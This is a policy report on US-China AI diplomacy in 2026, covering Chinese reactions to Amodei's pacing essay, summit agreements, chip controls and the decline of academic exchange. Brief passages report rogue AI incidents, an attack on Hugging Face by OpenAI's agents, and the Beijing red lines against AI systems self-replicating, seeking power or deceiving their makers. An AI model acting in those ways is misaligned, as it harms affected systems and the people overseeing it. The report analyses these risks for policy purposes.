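Global Times responded first, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September. It argued that the essay might look like a concern for global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* later attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi instead. Global Times is a state newspaper, and its editorials are usually harsher than what Chinese leaders say.

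When a journalist asked about the essay on Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. KPBS reported that he was objecting to Amodei's dire warnings about China. He added that all parties should work together on AI, but did not claim that the technology was safe.

China Daily took the same position on Monday but examined the plan more closely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both supported Amodei's call, and the newspaper called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* quotes the editorial's comparison of the three companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This is a reasonable criticism of a plan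 in which companies in democracies set the limits and China joins afterwards, although Amodei said the steps need not happen in order. The editorial ended by supporting the official talks and calling for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the same Sunday as the Global Times editorial. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, which KPBS takes as a reference to the United States. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), his top concern is the harm to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyber attacks that harvest personal data. He does not mention human extinction. Thorbecke treats the essay as separate from the replies to Amodei, and a minister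 probably would not draft and clear such a text overnight.

Chen's second fear had a recent example. Earlier in September, the California security company Calif had shown how it could use AI tools to simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. An American company had in effect demonstrated a weapon against the app. Calif confirmed that Tencent, WeChat's owner, had dealt with the weakness, so the work also made the app safer.

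The replies came during another quarrel about distillation. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Amodei's request for a crackdown on distillation therefore reached Beijing as part of a dispute with the American government, although he wrote as the head of a company.

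### Did Beijing reject the risk, the remedy or the sponsor?

On 14 September, the day of the foreign ministry's reply, China published an updated version of its AI safety governance framework. An official standards body had drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework says AI is showing a tendency toward "recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down. It also calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology "may exceed human anticipation and control".

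The drafters must have held this concern already, since a government could hardly have written a technical framework in two days to answer an American essay. The document is therefore good evidence that Beijing did not reject the risk, though weaker evidence of how high the risk ranks. According to other reporting, Chinese companies and policymakers thought self-improving AI was still far off, and officials can note a tendency without expecting it to matter soon. Chen's essay also suggests that the security ministry worries more about people using AI against the state than about AI escaping human control.

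The framework's call for "vigilance" falls well short of a call to slow down, and ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead* reports that Xi, like Trump, resisted American technology companies' appeals for a slowdown. But the Chinese replies concentrated on the chip controls and on who would write the rules. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications and technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow its development. Governments often apply pressure while they negotiate, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but Xiang does identify a weakness in the offer. Amodei would keep the controls whether or not China agreed to slow down, so China could gain only a safer world and a promise of American restraint by agreeing.

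Nobody with the authority to make that promise offered it to China. Amodei can slow Anthropic, but he cannot bind OpenAI, let alone the United States, and Trump dismissed guardrails two days after the essay appeared. We therefore can't infer from the Chinese replies how Beijing would respond if the American government proposed equal limits on both countries.

Beijing objected most clearly to the sponsor. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Some Americans were just as suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. He wants governments, rather than the leading company, to decide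 how fast everyone may develop AI.

Anthropic could gain or lose commercially from a pause. A pause would help the leading company if it kept competitors from catching up, but it would also delay the most valuable models. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is some evidence of sincerity, since it exposes the company's work to outsiders. However, the promise does not require Anthropic to slow down, so a Chinese sceptic would learn little from it about whether the company would do so.

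The distrust extended to people who agreed with much of the diagnosis. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that AI would probably match his specialised programming within a year. He said he kept working because other companies would carry on if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei says much the same about commercial competition. But Liu wanted the most capable AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* calls the comparison abhorrent and reports that comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down. People who comment on a viral post are a poor sample of Chinese researchers, but an agreement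 on pacing would need the help of engineers like Liu.

Amodei's wording made this worse. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China could not be expected to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but conceded that the study did not test political leaders. Chinese leaders did go ahead with the talks that month, but they were dealing with Trump's government, which had rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown as firmly as they had.

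This evidence suggests that Beijing agreed with much of the essay's warning about risk, rejected the half of the remedy that concerned chips, and distrusted the sponsor. Its view of pacing AI development on equal terms remains unknown. Americans who read only the "Cold War playbook" headline would have missed that China's own regulators were worried about AI improving itself, and Chinese readers who knew the essay only from Global Times could easily have missed how much of it concerned limits on American companies.

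### The Washington agreement

Officials from both governments met before the summit, as planned. Bessent focused on an incident channel in these meetings, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

The Center for American Progress wanted the September session to begin discussing how the two countries might moderate the speed of AI development, because recent incidents with rogue AI had made the subject urgent, though it did not expect a treaty. Trump ruled out that discussion in advance by signalling that Washington did not want to slow down, as Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reported. Xi told him that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology "under human control" and develop it "for good". Xi also asked for better crisis management and more contact between the two militaries.

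Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House dinner. Business Today's list of technology executives does not include Amodei.

After the summit the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel to help calm serious incidents. As part of a larger package, the two governments also agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and continued to discuss American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths. The package did not include chips, and Greer told reporters that the talks had not covered even a small quantity of the most advanced ones, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology".

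China thus accepted a dialogue and a channel without getting chips in return, as it had accepted the nuclear statement in Lima. But none of the three limits what Chinese developers can build.

The incident channel has a clearer purpose than the dialogue, but InfoCom notes that the September announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the choice of incidents matters. It did little economic damage and hurt nobody, so a government could have treated it as a company's embarrassment and kept quiet, yet it was the clearest warning so far of what a more capable swarm might do. Limiting the channel to incidents that have already threatened national security would exclude the near misses from which each side could learn most. But each report of a near miss would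 reveal something about what the sender's models can do, so a suspicious government would hesitate to send it.

Greer told Al Jazeera that most governments have no department for AI, so it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong. He compared the kind of contact needed to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House. The leaders on that link commanded their own missiles, but an official contacted about an AI incident may first have to ask a private company what happened.

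The dispute over the name began earlier in the week of the summit, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump was more cautious in his own post, writing that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese announcement continued to call the technology AI.

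The disagreement does little harm as long as both governments know they mean the same technology. It would matter more if they wrote rules, because a company could try to escape them by arguing that its model was not super intelligent. The two governments gave different accounts of a word that everyone at the dinner could hear, so they may also disagree about promises that are harder to observe.

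### The November chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules addressed the rental gap in the controls that McGuire had wanted Washington to close. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them.

Trump and Xi met three days later in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Washington had again tightened its controls close to a diplomatic event, timing that Xiao Qian had asked both governments to avoid. Chinese analysts who see American safety offers as a trap could now cite another example.

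Xi nevertheless kept AI on the agenda. According to the Chinese account, he told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on the risks of AI. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced, but did not suggest ending the talks. Beijing seems to have separated the two subjects in practice, as many American supporters of the talks had asked. It may find this harder if the two governments move from warning each other about accidents to discussing measures that would slow Chinese companies.

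Bessent made the most important claim about the meeting when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him alongside Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

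Xinhua's sentence doesn't mention the armed forces. Xi had also used the phrase about human control in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, so its appearance in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new promise. The English versions also differ on whether the risks are "security risks", as Rediff quotes Xinhua, or "safety risks", as Global Times reports Xi's words. Both terms almost certainly translate the Chinese word anquan.

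| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Both |
| "Super intelligence" as a shared term | Both presidents agreed to use it | Continues to use "AI" | United States only |
| Human control of AI in general | Implied by Bessent's remarks | AI should always remain under human control | Both, in broad terms |
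| Humans involved in any military decision | Agreed in Shenzhen | Not mentioned | United States only |
| No autonomous AI in major military actions | Agreed in Shenzhen | Not mentioned | United States only |
| Chip controls | Will continue | Opposed the rule of 16 November | Both acknowledge the dispute |

Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific agreement. In May, Bessent had announced a protocol on best practices, while the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only a dialogue with very broad aims. Or Xi may have agreed in conversation but not wanted to commit the Chinese military in public. The Lima statement makes the first explanation more likely, because in it both governments made that commitment publicly.

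Even if Xi agreed, Bessent's wording would leave the armed forces a lot of freedom. A person could be "involved" by approving a list of targets that a machine had chosen, or by starting a mission and letting the machine finish it. The ban on autonomy applies only to "major" actions, and a single drone that selects its own target may not count as one. The Lima sentence covered only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer because there is little doubt about what using one means.

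The Shenzhen summit somewhat reassured Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, about how long American policy would last. Trump's party had just suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, and Wu thought Trump's commitment to good relations showed that the result had not changed his basic approach to China. Wu's view does not address the Chinese worry about the next president.

The progress of the dialogue itself is less clear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. Greer expected another meeting within a month of the September summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the session due by November as the "next exchange", which would make the September talks the first. Global Times' account of the Shenzhen meeting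 mentions no session since the September talks. Trump and Xi could meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again asked the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he praised the White House for its work on the incident channel. Most of the essay concerned American law. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

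American limits of this kind would address the Chinese complaint that Washington accepts no restraint itself, but they would leave in place the chip controls, which are Beijing's main objection.

A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, criticised Amodei for relying too much on a slowdown at home. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing and trying to slow China down.

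A pause would be the sort of sacrifice Chinese sceptics say they want to see, and Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss than an essay. But the American lead would shrink for as long as the negotiations lasted. A Chinese government that wanted only to catch up would therefore have good reason to prolong them, and in the first months Washington could not easily distinguish it from one negotiating in good faith.

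## How distrust has changed exchanges between scholars since 2018

An agreement to slow AI would depend on people who can judge what the other country's laboratories are doing. Many of them are researchers who have studied, published or taught with colleagues there. Since 2018, these contacts have become a career risk in both countries. American professors who maintain them may lose grants or face investigation, while Chinese professors may lose permission to travel or find that their foreign publications no longer count at home.

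### The China Initiative

On 1 November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Prosecutors also used it against academics, usually for offences such as not telling a university or funding agency about Chinese grants and posts, rather than for spying. Lying to a funding agency can be a crime, but universities had often handled such omissions themselves.

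Prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative had mixed results. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, in December 2021 of lying about his Chinese funding. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the programme by December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

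The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said that he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Prosecutors can still bring the same charges. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

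The Asian American Scholar Forum surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and Yu Xie of Princeton and his colleagues analysed the responses. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. The forum had campaigned against the China Initiative, and frightened people had more reason to answer, so these percentages may be too high for academics of Chinese descent as a whole.

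The second survey, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, included a comparison group. It covered nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 universities in 2021. About 42% of those of Chinese descent felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with 9% of the others. About 51% reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. These respondents also chose whether to answer, but general mistrust of government can't explain a gap that large.

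Xie's team found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after 2018, although the pandemic and better jobs in China, rather than fear, could explain part of the rise. In AI, however, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. These researchers were unusually well paid and sought after, so a young scholar choosing where to study might well decide differently.

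### Funding rules and visas

The American research-security rules now in force mostly require disclosure. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required funding agencies to standardise what applicants must disclose about foreign support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards, and since October 2025 the National Science Foundation has required applicants to take research-security training. These measures do not prohibit Americans from writing papers with Chinese colleagues.

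Two bills in 2025 would have gone much further. In January, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations. His bill did not get out of committee that year. In September the House added the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to anyone who had worked with institutions tied to China or other "adversary" countries in the previous five years, and co-writing a paper could count as working with them. Negotiators left it out of the final law in December.

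Supporters of the SAFE Research Act had evidence of a real problem. The House committee on China reported in September 2025 that researchers with Pentagon funding had co-written about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in two years, and that more than half involved institutions linked to China's defence research. But the bill was much broader, and would also have covered work on making models safer.

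A bill can discourage research even if it fails. As an invented example, suppose a professor expects to need $2 million in federal grants and sees a 10% chance that Congress will pass a law denying them to anyone who published a joint paper in the previous five years. A joint paper today then has an expected cost of $200,000, a large amount for one publication. Defeating one bill lowers the 10% chance but does not eliminate it, because the next bill could cover the same years.

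A proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020 tightened visa rules by barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Washington has published no list of those organisations, so applicants can't be sure whether their university counts as one. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Biden kept the rule, which has no end date.

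Other American signals have been contradictory. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May 2025 that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research, and American officials said it would not support work on AI. When access to Anthropic's newest models was suspended in June 2026, nationality became a barrier to using the technology as well as studying it.

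Scholars respond to the uncertainty by avoiding more than the law requires. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes an American computer science professor who says that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". His own research is public, but he is careful about contact with Chinese colleagues and rarely sees applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. Ren Mengye of New York University told the same publication that people worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

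### Travel and state security in China

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain an executive to use in negotiations. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

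Beijing has published no such order. The guidance appears to be informal, so those who receive it cannot appeal it or tell when it has lapsed. Companies have added their own limits. The technology news site The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly stopped two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). That case concerned an investment, but other researchers could see that the state was willing to stop AI specialists from leaving.

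China's laws also make foreign contacts riskier. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in July 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry someone who studies chips or model testing. Under the state secrets law, revised in May 2024, people whose jobs give them access to secrets need approval to go abroad. The Ministry of State Security also publishes warnings on social media, and in 2024 it cautioned students that foreign spies might pose as scholars, researchers or consultants. These warnings have no legal force, but they give a department head a reason to ask why a colleague is corresponding with an American think tank.

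Americans have reasons to stay away from China as well. Chinese authorities can stop a foreigner from leaving during an investigation or a civil dispute, and the US State Department warns travellers about this. The number of Americans studying in China fell from about 11,000 before the pandemic to fewer than 1,000 in 2024, though pandemic border closures caused much of the drop.

The Chinese limits don't affect everyone equally. The reported guidance was aimed at people who build advanced systems, because they know things their government wants to protect. They are also the people an American safety researcher would most want to question. Fu Ying, however, could speak in Munich in February 2026, and scholars from Tsinghua and Fudan still meet Americans regularly.

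### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the leading AI research conference, nearly lost many of its Chinese authors because of a mistaken web link. A California foundation runs NeurIPS and must obey American sanctions law. The conference's new handbook stated that the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

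The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool covering more restrictions than the conference had to enforce. The tool includes the list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may not do business, and which Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista describes as often used against militants and drug traffickers. It also includes a list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties, such as Huawei and SenseTime, but that list only stops Americans from trading in the companies' securities. Anyone who used the tool to decide who could submit a paper would therefore have wrongly applied this securities restriction to authors.

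The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March, two days after the handbook appeared. It urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). Chinese universities often use such lists to evaluate staff. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped paying for scholars to attend. It also declared in its *Statement* (2026) that papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for its projects.

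NeurIPS apologised the same day. It changed the link, clarified its policy and blamed the mistake on miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). But the underlying law has not changed, and the handbook still notes that the foundation must comply with American sanctions.

American law has interfered with scientific publishing before, and scientists have sometimes got the rules relaxed. According to The Transmitter, the Treasury in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the restriction within days after the Commerce Department clarified its rules. Both IEEE and NeurIPS restricted more than the law required and retreated when scientists objected. Yasser Roudi of King's College London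 asked whether NeurIPS had at least sought exemptions for sanctioned institutions. NeurIPS could reasonably publish the answer in a handbook.

China had the leverage to force a quick retreat. The Wire China reports that Chinese institutions had overtaken American ones in the number of papers presented at the conference in 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* adds that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation on accepted papers that year.

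But CAST kept its penalty after the apology. An American could see this as punishment for an error the organisers had already corrected. A Chinese scientist could reply that the error showed how easily Americans could exclude Chinese researchers from a conference their careers depend on. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

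The penalty is narrower than a ban. It applies only to CAST's own funding, and CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence if Chinese scientific societies evaluate them. The effect on reputation may be wider. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit in 2026, for fear that colleagues would consider it "politically incorrect". Others stayed involved, and the organisers of the 2026 conference, due to open in Sydney on 6 December, include people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

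### What happened to joint research

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used data from a Georgetown University tracker to calculate the percentage of American AI safety papers each year that had a co-author from each foreign country. A paper with one Chinese and one British co-author counted for both countries. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

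China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors in 2017 and stayed first. But a "significant majority" of the research had no foreign co-author, so the share with a Chinese one must have been well below half. China could also have stayed first while its share fell, so the ranking is a poor guide to the trend. The count stops just as the October 2022 chip controls took effect.

Newer figures cover AI in general instead of safety research.

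| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI papers over about ten years | More than 46,000, the most of any two countries | Whether the number is rising or falling |
| Joint AI research over 25 years | Peaked in 2019 | Why it fell afterwards |
| Joint papers at NeurIPS 2024 | 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) | Work presented elsewhere |
| Joint papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) | Work presented elsewhere |

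The first figure comes from The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). The second comes from Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications and described her results to The Wire China. The conference counts are from WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, which calls collaboration "fairly constant". That description is fair because the difference between 3.0% and 2.7% is small enough to be chance. Both percentages could still be well below the 2019 level.

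The 2019 peak fits the theory that the China Initiative frightened people away, since a project that began before the programme might be published a year later. It also fits other explanations, such as China closing its borders early in 2020, because scientists who cannot visit each other start fewer projects.

The share of Chinese papers with American co-authors can also fall because China's total output grows. If Chinese researchers write 100 papers a year with Americans while their total output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the joint share falls from 10% to 5% even if no partnership ends. Something like this has probably happened. Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?* reports that 20% of papers by researchers in China in 2023, across all subjects, had a co-author from another country, the lowest share in a decade. American policy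 toward Chinese scholars can't explain all of that decline.

These counts go by where authors work. A paper by two Tsinghua graduates, one in Beijing and one at Stanford, counts as cooperation between countries, but if both work at Stanford it counts as American. The dozens of researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the United States therefore add to the joint total only if they write with someone in China, which the investigations made risky.

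### The dialogues that continued

The unofficial talks did not decline in the same way. Concordia AI has counted about a dozen Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. China Focus attributes their survival partly to funding from private foundations, which a change of president does not cut off. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the dialogue between Brookings and CISS. American and Chinese cooperation on climate change, by contrast, relied on leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

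| Exchange | Who took part | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings and CISS, since October 2019 | Nearly 40 experts from both countries | An interim report and glossaries of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023 | Leading AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao | Joint statements, including five "red lines" agreed in Beijing in March 2024 |
| Singapore conference on AI, April 2025 | Researchers from several countries | A list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries |
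| Safe AI Forum and Fudan University, 10 March 2026 | Specialists in AI governance | A comparison of the two countries' rules for frontier AI |

The dialogue between Brookings and CISS had met 14 times by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to CISS. The glossaries list American and Chinese definitions side by side without requiring agreement on one. They can help a negotiator understand what the other delegation means by "frontier model". But officials in either country can ignore the definitions, and China Focus points out that no procedure feeds them into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

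The scientists' dialogues went further, because participants agreed in the Beijing red lines that AI systems should never copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out serious cyber attacks, or deceive their makers. The agreement shows that prominent researchers in both countries shared these fears two years before the presidents discussed them in Beijing. However, it did not bind any laboratory, and it gave neither government any right to information when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

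At the more modest Fudan meeting, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American organisation behind the scientists' dialogues, discussed international coordination with Chinese scholars. Fudan published an account four days later. China Focus mentions no joint statement.

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders took a more public approach by inviting Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to discuss AI safety and US-China cooperation. Geopolitechs reports the invitation but no resulting agreement or policy. The invitation was valuable mainly because it gave the two scholars access to an elected politician, which most Track 2 participants lack.

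### Do the dialogues reduce misunderstanding?

People who attend these meetings generally believe the meetings help. Xiao Qian writes in the CISS report that they reduce misjudgement, and that experts on both sides share many of the same worries despite their political differences. A participant writing in Geopolitechs was impressed by how well some Americans understood Chinese AI policy, and found that each side gradually learned what the other really worried about. In an essay in the CISS report, Qi Haotian of Peking University claims that the talks have had "actual policy influence", but he gives no example.

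This testimony comes from people who chose to attend the meetings and want them to continue. Some of them have considered whether Track 2 is "merely talking", which was a topic in CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast that Xiao hosts. The podcast also discussed whether dialogue makes policy more predictable. The claim about predictability would be easy to test. Participants could write down what they expect the other government to do over the next year, and somebody could compare their forecasts with those of similar experts who did not attend.

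The official record offers only limited evidence that dialogues between scholars help official talks. The dialogue between Brookings and CISS reportedly helped to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, yet the two delegations arrived expecting to discuss different things. Either the experts had misunderstood what each government wanted, or their governments had not listened to them. China Focus suggests that experts often go unheard in Washington, where the people who attend dialogues and the people who brief Congress on China belong to largely separate professional circles. The agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November was a better result, but officials had their own reasons to want it.

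Self-selection makes it easier for participants to agree than it would be for their wider expert communities. If only one expert in ten in each country fears losing control of AI, an organiser can still fill a meeting with people who do, and they will sign a statement that 90% of their colleagues would reject. This is more likely because many of the American donors are committed to AI safety. The Brookings dialogue is less open to this objection than the scientists' meetings because it also covers military AI and international security, which attract people with other priorities.

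Some participants can't speak freely. China Focus notes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a message from the state, because Chinese institutes tend to be closer to government. That closeness may also let Chinese scholars take ideas to officials more easily than Americans can. An official message may still be useful to a visitor who wants to learn Beijing's position, as long as the visitor doesn't mistake it for a scholar's private doubts.

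The talks still cover a limited range of topics. Dong Ting of CISS observes that they have expanded from military AI to frontier models, biology and cyber attacks, but have hardly touched disinformation. When disinformation does come up internationally, she writes, it is usually as an accusation. Misunderstanding could do real harm on a subject where each government accuses the other.

Sceptics also worry that participants could pass on useful knowledge at a meeting. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers need these techniques to discover what a dangerous model can do, but a developer can also use them to improve a product. A good test of a dangerous ability might also help someone trying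 to build that ability measure their progress.

The risk of leaking secrets depends on who attends an exchange and what they share. Most of the published results are definitions and general principles, which would teach a rival laboratory almost nothing. Engineers comparing their best methods for testing models would reveal more, but they might also learn much more about whether the other side takes the danger seriously. The exchanges least likely to leak secrets may therefore do the least to reduce distrust.

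China Focus urges American officials to regard Track 2 research as "intelligence, not concession", and Congress to stop making funding depend on avoiding Chinese partners. Describing the research as intelligence might persuade a sceptical member of Congress to leave the scholars alone, but it would also confirm what the Ministry of State Security tells Chinese students, that foreign academics may be gathering intelligence.

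## Proposals for safety cooperation that need little trust

Some specialists in the unofficial dialogues have proposed forms of cooperation that would be useful even if each side assumed the other was gathering intelligence. Their proposals became more relevant on 20 November 2026, when Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

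### Acting separately and comparing notes

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own country's models safer, whatever the other did, because it thought its own security depended on that. Officials would meet to warn each other about new threats and to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator, but neither side would have to hand over a model. Scholars could handle the less sensitive subjects in Track 2 talks.

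Sheehan decides what to share by comparing a technique's effects on safety and capability. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. This rule is hard to apply because there is no agreed scale for how much safer one model is than another. If American laboratories already used the technique, sharing it would give only China the 2% gain, and Chinese companies would also have a safer product to sell. When direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

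Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from how China's compulsory registration and testing work in practice, including how experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards, without copying its political controls. He also expects that some future advances in testing may come from Chinese researchers, who have been inventive with far less computing power. An exchange that benefits both countries is easier to defend in Washington and Beijing than one in which the United States teaches its rival and learns nothing in return.

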